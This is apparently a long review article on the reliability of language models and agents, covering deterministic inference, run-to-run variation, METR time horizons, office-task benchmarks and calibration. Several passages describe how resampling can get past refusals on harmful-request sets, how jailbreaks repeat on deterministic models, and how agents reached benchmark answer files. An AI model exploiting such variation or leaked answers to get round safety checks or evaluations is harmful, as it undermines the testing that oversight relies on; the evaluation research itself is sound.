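Debugging is the most common use of deterministic inference. If a developer changes a program and the model's answer changes too, under ordinary inference the cause could be either the new code or the server's load. Deterministic inference rules out the load. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists debugging and testing among the reasons to use it, and Gond and colleagues add safety audits and evaluations, where a second team may need to confirm exactly what the first team saw.

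Repeatability could also help auditors check that a provider ran the model it claimed to run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so an auditor can only check whether the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. The paper is mainly about how developers build a model from its code and data, but the same check works for individual answers. An auditor with the same weights, software and type of chip could rerun some of the provider's recorded requests and compare the results. The auditor would have to tolerate the small differences that ordinary inference produces, and a provider could hide a slightly cheaper version of the model within that tolerance. Deterministic inference would make the tolerance unnecessary, so any difference would need an explanation.

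This check is easiest for open-weight models. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor access to the weights. A match would apply only to the requests the auditor reran, and a mismatch could have an innocent cause, such as a software update.

A third use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers usually generate the attempts with one program and calculate the adjustments with another. The two programs round numbers differently, so the training program works from slightly wrong probabilities for the attempts.

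In one Thinking Machines experiment, the model's success rate collapsed partway through training. When the company made the arithmetic in the two programs identical, the mismatch between them fell to zero and training went smoothly. A standard statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse, so matching the arithmetic is not the only remedy. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that matching the arithmetic made training take 2.4 times as long for a small model.

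Unlike a statistical correction, exact arithmetic lets developers repeat a whole training run. LMSYS reports two independent runs with identical results throughout. If a model develops an undesirable behaviour in training, developers could repeat the run with one thing changed and see whether the behaviour still appears.

### Fixed answers can be wrong

Making a model's answers repeatable does not make them correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a program that gave every token a score of zero and always output the same token would satisfy their definition perfectly. More realistically, a medical chatbot might give the wrong dose for a drug on 5% of runs. With a fixed seed, everyone who asks the question in the same words might get the right dose, or they might all get the wrong one.

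If a model repeats an error whenever it gets the same prompt, testers who send that prompt will certainly find the error, and they can confirm that a repair worked. But repeatable errors are also more useful to attackers. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues against making deterministic inference the norm, that a prompt that gets past a deterministic model's safeguards once will do so every time.

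Determinism also does not guarantee similar outputs when even one character of the prompt changes, because the definition applies only when prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂). The subscription chatbot that handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" could be deterministic. Users rarely phrase a request in exactly the same way, so a deterministic system can seem just as erratic to them as a nondeterministic one.

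### Does fixed decoding hide failures?

Joshi and colleagues make the stronger claim that testing a model only at temperature zero makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt with probability q under normal sampling, but a harmless one at temperature zero. A tester who looks only at the temperature-zero answer will record no risk, but someone who samples k answers will see at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the pass@k formula with harm in place of success. If q is 1% and k is 16, this is about 15%. Users can easily get 16 answers by pressing a "regenerate" button repeatedly.

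The paper reports large effects of this kind for seven models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill gave harmful answers to 3% of the prompts at temperature zero, but to 28% when it had eight tries at each. The figures for Phi-2, a weaker model, were 60% and 75%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that testing at temperature zero hides more of the risk in more capable models.

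These numbers are doubtful because the paper does not make clear which of its results are measurements. It describes its experiments as if the models had really been run, but the caption to the safety results introduces the main finding with "In our simulations". The caption to a table of results on reasoning problems refers to "simulated values", and a third caption marks its figure as a placeholder.

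Even if the numbers are real, the comparison is unfair because it sets one answer at temperature zero against the worst of eight sampled answers. Any system whose answers vary will fail more often if it has eight chances. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 28% chance of at least one harmful answer in eight would mean a 4% chance for each answer, hardly more than the 3% at temperature zero. The risk per answer would be higher if the harmful answers were concentrated on a few prompts, but the paper's table does not give it. The reasoning results have a similar flaw, because they compare a single attempt with pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right.

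The paper's test of rewording is somewhat fairer. Joshi and colleagues reworded questions from standard language tests and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They report that Claude kept 79% to 82% at temperature zero, and 85% to 91% when they took the most common of ten sampled answers. This supports the point that fixed answers are sensitive to wording. But voting among ten answers is a well-known way to improve accuracy, so the gain may come from the voting rather than the randomness of any single answer.

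The basic argument follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on any of these experiments. If a deployed system samples its answers, testing it only at temperature zero will miss failures that its users will encounter. Such testing can also overstate how often a model fails. If a model gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, its answer at temperature zero may well be the harmful one, and the model would then appear to fail every time.

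### Repeatable on demand

The argument is against testing at temperature zero, which deterministic inference does not require. A tester can send a prompt with 1,000 different seeds, count the harmful answers to estimate q, and then reproduce any of them exactly from its seed. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the deterministic mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user chooses another, so a tester who forgets to change the seed could collect the same answer 1,000 times and conclude that the model never varies.

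Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend fixed seeds for evaluations, and they regard exact repetition as essential for regression testing (checking that an update has not broken anything), forensic analysis and scientific audits. But they object to making exact repetition the default for everything, writing that bitwise determinism is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the kinds of reproducibility that matter most.

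Determinism also seems neither sufficient nor necessary for dependable behaviour. The chatbot that always gives the wrong dose is deterministic but not dependable, while the refund agent can be relied on to pay the right amount even though its wording varies. A nondeterministic system that sometimes fails can still be usable if its failure rate is low and stable enough for its owner to plan around.

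Still, a deployed system should be repeatable when needed, because engineers can study a failure they can reproduce. LLM-42 is designed for this, with a setting that makes individual requests deterministic while the others run at nearly full speed. An agent would also need a record of what its tools returned, because a web search can return different results even when the model's computation is deterministic.

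The main difficulty is that somebody has to choose the deterministic setting before the model answers. The exact wording of an answer generated without it may have depended on the other requests in the batch, so a deterministic rerun might not reproduce that answer. Nobody knows in advance which answers will matter, so a provider that wants to be able to reproduce any of them has to use the setting on every request and accept the extra cost.

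## How much behaviour changes from one run to the next

Without deterministic inference, testers can learn how much a system's behaviour varies only by giving it the same request many times and counting the differences. The count depends on whether they compare wording, task results or refusals.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that people find fairly easy but that requires several steps, such as finding a fact on a website and combining it with a figure in a spreadsheet. The second was 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent changes or cancels flights for a simulated customer and passes only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Rabanser and colleagues left out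 the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was zero wherever customers could set it, which ruled out the random draw, so any variation in those runs had other causes, such as server load. Reasoning models had no temperature setting and ran on their providers' defaults, so some of their variation probably comes from the random draw.

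The next tests changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. For example, a long question about the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" A separate test injected faults such as timeouts and error messages with a probability of 20%, and another renamed parts of the tools and changed the format of the data they returned.

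Outcome consistency is again the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task can score only 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 for a four-to-one split or 0.04 for a three-to-two split.

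Five runs can agree by luck, so the measured score is somewhat too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every run has a true consistency of 0, but would average 0.2 in this test. With a true consistency of C and K independent runs, the expected score is C + (1 − C)/K. The true value for a measured score of 0.83 is therefore probably about 0.79.

Scores from the first version of the study can't be compared with the final ones. The original formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task whose runs disagreed at all, so a four-to-one split scored the same as a three-to-two split.

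### How consistent the agents were

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, ranks the 15 agents by overall reliability. The table shows five of them as they stood in late November 2026. The last column gives the share of their normal accuracy that the agents kept when given the reworded instructions.

| Rank | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Accuracy kept after rewording |
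|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The consistency scores are easier to interpret as the share of tasks with mixed results across the five runs. Each such task loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, depending on how the runs split. The top-ranked agent's score of 0.83 means that between 18% and 27% of tasks had mixed results. For the seventh-ranked agent, which has the lowest consistency of all 15, the range is 47% to 70%. These shares are large given that the tests mostly excluded the random draw.

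The agent in last place fails five times out of six, yet its consistency is close to that of the leaders, because always failing counts as consistent. The study also found, surprisingly, that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs differ more. That may be right, but low accuracy could also explain at least part of the effect. An agent with 17% accuracy cannot score below 0.44 for consistency, however erratic it is, because most of its runs fail, whereas one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

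Agents often reached the same outcome in different ways from one run to the next. The mix of actions they chose was fairly consistent, scoring 0.77 to 0.90 on the dashboard, but the order was less so, scoring 0.58 to 0.78. Their use of resources such as time and money also varied. The resource score is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of these quantities between runs, divided by their mean. Agents scored 0.68 to 0.81, which means these quantities typically varied by 21% to 39% of their average.

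Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, consistency either rose or fell steadily across GAIA's three levels of question difficulty. One might have expected the most variation at the middle level, because an agent should nearly always pass easy questions and fail hard ones.

Newer models are much more accurate than those of early 2024, but their overall reliability has risen only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where, according to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The overall reliability score doesn't measure only variation between runs, because it also includes how well agents judge their own chances of success. The dashboard has no results yet for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models, so it leaves out the strongest models now in use.

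### Typos did more damage than broken tools

The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. On the dashboard, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. Renaming tools and altering formats also had little effect on most agents' accuracy. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to between 76% and 96% of its normal level. The top-ranked agent's accuracy would drop from about 75% to about 63%.

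Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive, though it makes some sense. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, so the model can try again. When a model misreads an instruction, its later input may not reveal the mistake.

Some of the drop in performance may also come from errors in the rewritten instructions. GPT-4o was told to preserve every detail, but the only automatic filter the paper describes removed versions shorter than ten characters. If a rewrite lost a detail, any resulting failure would count against the agent. The score could also miss some sensitivity to wording, because it compares averages. If rewording made an agent pass ten tasks it had failed before and fail ten it had passed, it would still get a perfect score of 1.

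Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to find where models broke rules in the airline tasks, for example by changing a booking without checking the customer's identity. The newest models broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and serious violations were rare.

The paper lists several limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran in only one harness per benchmark, so a different harness might have given different results. Choosing the measures and weighting them equally were partly matters of judgement. Agents may also be less consistent in ordinary use than in these tests, because many work best at temperatures above zero.

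While auditing their harness for the final version, the Princeton researchers found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA tasks, either in a file stored alongside the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing software component had also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail. Both faults would make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it would succeed whenever it copied an answer and fail whenever it was given a spreadsheet. The researchers fixed both before producing the current scores.

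### Refusals that change

Those tests used only legitimate tasks. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) studied whether a model that refuses a harmful request once will refuse it again. It used 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all 70,080 answers as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

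A request counts as flipped if its label changed at least once. The table gives the share of requests that flipped across all 20 settings and across the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | All 20 settings | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

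The study's headline figures, 18% to 28% in the first column, make refusals sound more erratic than they are. One odd answer in 20 is enough to count as a flip. Larsen also reports that only 7% to 12% of requests had fewer than 16 of 20 answers with the same label. Many flips were between a refusal and a partial answer, which may just be a refusal with some general information attached. If partial answers count as refusals, the average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure better reflects how often a model refuses on one run and fully complies on another.

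Raising the temperature produced more flips but did not make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suspects that the text became less coherent at that setting, so fewer answers were useful. The result still counts against the view of Joshi and colleagues that testing at temperature zero hides risk, at least when a user asks only once rather than repeatedly.

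Larsen estimated how many attempts such a user would need. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, the model complied at least once in 20 answers. In the median case among these, a user could expect to succeed after two attempts, which means the model complied about half the time. The models had therefore hardly learned to refuse many of these requests. In the other 87% of combinations, the model never fully complied in 20 attempts.

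Stability depended heavily on the subject of the request. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, such as passages from books, 89% were unstable by the 16-out-of-20 standard. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen attributes this to training, which he argues gives models clear guidance about self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. These figures are rough, because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. They imply about 130 unstable requests in the first three categories, but the study reports no more than 125 for any model across all subjects, so either some requests belong to two categories or there is a small error. Even so, copyright seems to account for most of the instability in the study, and responses to requests for dangerous help were considerably steadier than the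 headline result suggests.

### How much of the change comes from the judge

Some of the flips come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that labelled the answers. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so it could give different labels to identical text. Larsen checked this using requests whose five answers at temperature zero were identical. Haiku gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

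For Qwen 2.5, at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature zero are therefore measurement errors, and the true number may be much larger. If Haiku's labels varied at the same rate on all 876 requests, they would produce about 51 mixed labels on their own, well over half the number of flips. This estimate is rough, because requests that always get the same answer may differ from the rest. Even so, these errors make the temperature-zero column in the table an unreliable measure of the models themselves, except perhaps for Llama.

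A second judge, the larger Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the answers from two of the models and agreed with Haiku 89% of the time. The flip rate for those two models falls from 26.8% to 17.5% when answers the judges disagreed on are excluded. This also removes some genuinely borderline cases, so the true rate is hard to determine.

Larsen leaves open whether larger models behave the same way. All four models in the study are small by current standards, and they ran without the standing instructions and misuse filters that commercial services often add. The requests were also plain ones that didn't try to get past the models' safeguards. The frontier models in the Princeton tests still gave mixed results on repeated tasks, so it would be surprising if their refusals were perfectly stable. But failing to rebook a flight is different from answering a harmful request, so the rate of one is weak evidence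 about the rate of the other.

### Longer tasks succeed less often

A long task has more points at which an agent can go wrong than a short one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success varies with the time a skilled person needs for the same task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and then runs an agent on each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. This length is measured in human working time, and agents usually finish much faster.

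*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. Anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how long a task it can complete 99% of the time, not 50%, and METR does not publish that figure.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, found that METR's early results fitted a model in which an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute that a person would need for the task. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, calls this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of success at a task of length t is

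S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at one length succeeds 64% of the time at twice that length. A version published by the research group Forethought compares H to the half-life of a radioactive substance. It also offers a reason why the hazard might be constant, which is that a task consists of many steps and any of them could end the attempt.

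Rearranging the formula gives the length at which an agent succeeds with probability q:

t = H × log₂(1/q)

If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human H = 27 hours, or more than three days of work, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human 27 × 0.322, or about 8.7 hours. For 99% success, the task length falls to 27 × 0.0145 hours, or about 23 minutes.

### The constant-hazard model is too optimistic

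METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which makes it possible to test the first of these predictions on earlier models.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 2 h 7 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |
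| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 1 h 50 min | 54 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 1 h 30 min |

The constant-hazard model predicts too long an 80% horizon for all six AI models, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.3. Their 80% horizons are between 10% and 26% of their 50% horizons, compared with the predicted 32%. At those ratios, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of between 2.6 and 6.9 hours, rather than 8.7. METR reads both horizons from a single fitted curve, so the 80% figures are not direct counts of successes. But the fitting procedure can make that curve steeper or shallower, so the curve would have matched the constant-hazard prediction if the data had.

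Ord has since abandoned the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, credits new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This adds one parameter, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, but starts high and then declines if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, and usually around 0.6. With k = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 4.1 hours, in the middle of the range that METR's ratios suggest. The 99% horizon is about 84 seconds, compared with 23 minutes when k = 1.

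The data cannot establish that an agent gets safer the longer it works, although the title of Ord's note could suggest this. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths, and does not use when in each run the agent went wrong. A declining hazard would also appear if some tasks suited the agent better than others. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% per human-minute for half of an agent's tasks and 0.1% for the other half. Among one-minute tasks, the average chance of failure is about 0.55%. Among ten-hour tasks, the agent almost never succeeds at the harder kind, so nearly all its successes are of the easier kind, and an extra minute carries only about a 0.1% chance of failure. The average hazard falls with task length, although it is constant within each kind.

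METR gives some evidence for this second reading. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task of that length. The share of tasks with mixed results, about a third, is within the range of the Princeton results.

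### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

Changing one parameter changed the estimate from 23 minutes to 84 seconds, which shows how little the available data constrain it. METR's own curve, a log-logistic, fits the results slightly better than the Weibull curve does. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve's. Ord considers the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that the 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

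More testing would help, but METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people accurately on short tasks. Faulty tasks would also have a large effect, because a perfect agent would score only 99% if one task in a hundred had a wrong answer key.

The time a task takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for AI over the range that matters. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time at two-minute tasks should therefore do nearly as well at half-hour ones, and a tiny error in the measured success rate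 could move the estimated horizon from one end of the range to the other.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too, particularly the long ones. The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a central estimate of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that many of the human times for long tasks are guesses. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR has since added harder tasks, but if the same factor applied to the 27-hour figure, the range would be about 12 to 62 hours.

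The trend is more certain, since ErnestScribbler found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The 80% horizons have also lengthened about as fast as the 50% ones. They rose about 300-fold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Agents have therefore become far more dependable on tasks of any given length, even though the Princeton scores, which discount accuracy, have barely changed. Success still falls off about as quickly as before when tasks approach the limit of what an agent can do.

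### Long jobs outside the benchmark

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Ordinary work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in method, because the estimates were converted from scores on a general capability index rather than measured by METR, and the companies' tasks were quite different.

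*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how agents fail at long office jobs. It contains 106 jobs that use 23 real business programs, such as accounting and project-management software, and most jobs involve two or more of them. A typical job takes over 100 steps and has 10 to 20 checkpoints, each of which tests one part of the result. The best agent passed 44% of the checkpoints, weighted by importance, but completed only four of the 106 jobs (3.8%).

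Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to errors compounding over independent steps, and conclude that near-zero completion rates are mathematically inevitable for current agents. But by the same arithmetic, an agent with a 44% chance of passing each of ten checkpoints would complete only about 0.03% of jobs, less than a hundredth of the observed rate. The agents' successes must have been concentrated in certain jobs, much as GPT-5's were in METR's tests.

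Failures also cluster, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. In one job, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create an accounting record for a company, Arcturus Digital. It also filled in the name of a contact person, and the software created a record for that person instead. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to the wrong record. The record was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because of the mistake.

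This dependence may partly explain why every agent passed fewer of the late checkpoints than the early ones. It also means that a small early difference between two runs can have a large effect on the score. When Shi and colleagues gave four of the agents three attempts at each job and kept the best, the average score rose by about 8 percentage points. Variation between runs therefore mattered, but even the best of three attempts usually left the job unfinished.

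## Whether failures can be anticipated

The safety of an agent that fails on one run in ten depends on whether anyone can tell which runs will fail. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 refunds and gets 100 of them wrong. If it reports doubt about exactly those 100, its owner can check them, give them to a person or decline them, and let the other 900 go through. If nothing marks the failures, checking 100 refunds at random will find only about ten of them. To find them all, the owner has to check all 1,000, so the agent saves hardly any work. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton researchers' summary of their tests, therefore calls a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures unacceptable for automated work.

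Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him he could claim the discount after his trip. Nothing in the answer suggested doubt, so he bought a full-price ticket. The airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

### Three ways to score a warning

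To measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the success rate, testers sort runs into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in group b and N is the total. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the error from 1 so that a higher score is better.

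AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means every success had higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

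The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1 too. The table shows the scores of three imaginary systems that each succeed on 80 out of 100 tasks.

| Confidence the system reports | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
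| 100% on every task | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 95% on its successes, 30% on its failures | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its owner learns no more from its reports than from its average accuracy. The third system has worse calibration but is far more useful, because its owner can check the 20 tasks with low confidence and find every failure. The second system shows a weakness in the calibration and Brier scores. If a system reports 100% confidence every time, both scores equal its accuracy, so they rise as it gets more accurate even though its reports remain useless for predicting failures.

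### How well agents rate their own work

Some earlier models' confidence ratings for their own answers were less accurate than random ratings. Scale AI reports that OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a calibration error of 83% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Random ratings would have given an error of 45%. The later o3 had an error of 34%, about the same as the 36% that random ratings would have given.

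After an agent finished a task in the Princeton tests, Rabanser and colleagues asked how confident it was. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not on the GAIA questions, where it was worse in some of the newest models. The table compares four Gemini models with GPT-5.5. The Gemini scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, and the GPT-5.5 scores come from the *Benchmark* page for GAIA and a page on *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

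| Agent | GAIA accuracy | GAIA calibration | GAIA discrimination | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench calibration | τ-bench discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 71.8% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.79 | 0.72 | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
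| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.88 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is better calibrated than Gemini 2.5 Flash on both benchmarks, but this may have little to do with better self-assessment. Its calibration scores almost equal its accuracy, as they would if it reported nearly 100% confidence every time. On GAIA its Brier score is 0.80, and reporting 79% on every question would have raised it to about 0.84. GPT-5.5's improvement looks more genuine because its calibration is well above its accuracy, and on τ-bench it scores higher than its predecessor GPT-5.2 on both calibration (0.89 against 0.73) and discrimination (0.72 against 0.57).

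The τ-bench discrimination scores are rough because they are based on few failures. With 26 tasks and five runs of each, an agent that is 80% accurate fails only about 26 of its 130 runs, often on the same few tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues use only the Brier score to represent predictability in their overall reliability score. An agent can therefore raise its reliability score just by becoming more accurate, which makes the small rise in overall reliability since 2024 even less impressive.

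No forecast made before a run can be perfect, because an agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next. The best possible forecast is the task's true success rate, p, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Averaged over all tasks, this error is (1 − C)/4, where C is the outcome consistency. The top-ranked agent on GAIA has a measured consistency of 0.84, or about 0.80 after correcting for chance agreement between its five runs. The smallest possible error is therefore about 0.05, which would give a Brier score (here, one minus the squared error) of 0.95. The agent actually scored 0.84, so only about a third of its error was unavoidable. The rest arose because the agent did not recognise which questions it was likely to get wrong.

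### What people expect

People who use AI often predict its failures by assuming that if a system can do hard tasks, it can also do easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. They used five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and questions about cities, and rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

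The models made fewer errors on questions that people thought easier, so human expectations gave some indication of where the models would fail. But the models still failed on some of the easiest questions in nearly every subject. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The paper gives the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed if the user types "3913 + 92 =" instead.

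Larger models trained to follow instructions were also less likely to avoid a question. Early models often gave no real answer, which at least alerted the user to the failure. Later models more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people checking answers to difficult questions frequently missed the errors.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people form expectations about what a language model can do. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, people usually didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them.

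The researchers then used these responses to model which questions people would give to different AI models. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse when mistakes were serious, because a few good answers led people to trust them with questions the models would get wrong.

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Someone who sees the first model fail at calculus will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. Someone who sees the second solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects. If they do, and their questions are evenly divided among the subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second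 model is more capable than the first.

The models in both studies are now old, so their specific mistakes are a poor guide to those of current models. But there is newer evidence that how hard a task is for people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian's 2026 analysis of METR's tests found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. In the Princeton tests, rewording the instructions for the GAIA questions reduced the agents' accuracy by between zero and about a third, though it should make little difference to a person.

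### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Another approach is to train a separate model to make the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes such models, called assessors, which learn from a record of the questions an AI system has answered correctly or incorrectly. Building an assessor for each new version of a model requires that version to answer many questions first. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) proposes a general assessor that needs a new model's results on only a small set of reference questions. The general assessor did about as well as assessors built for a single model when the new questions resembled the ones used in training.

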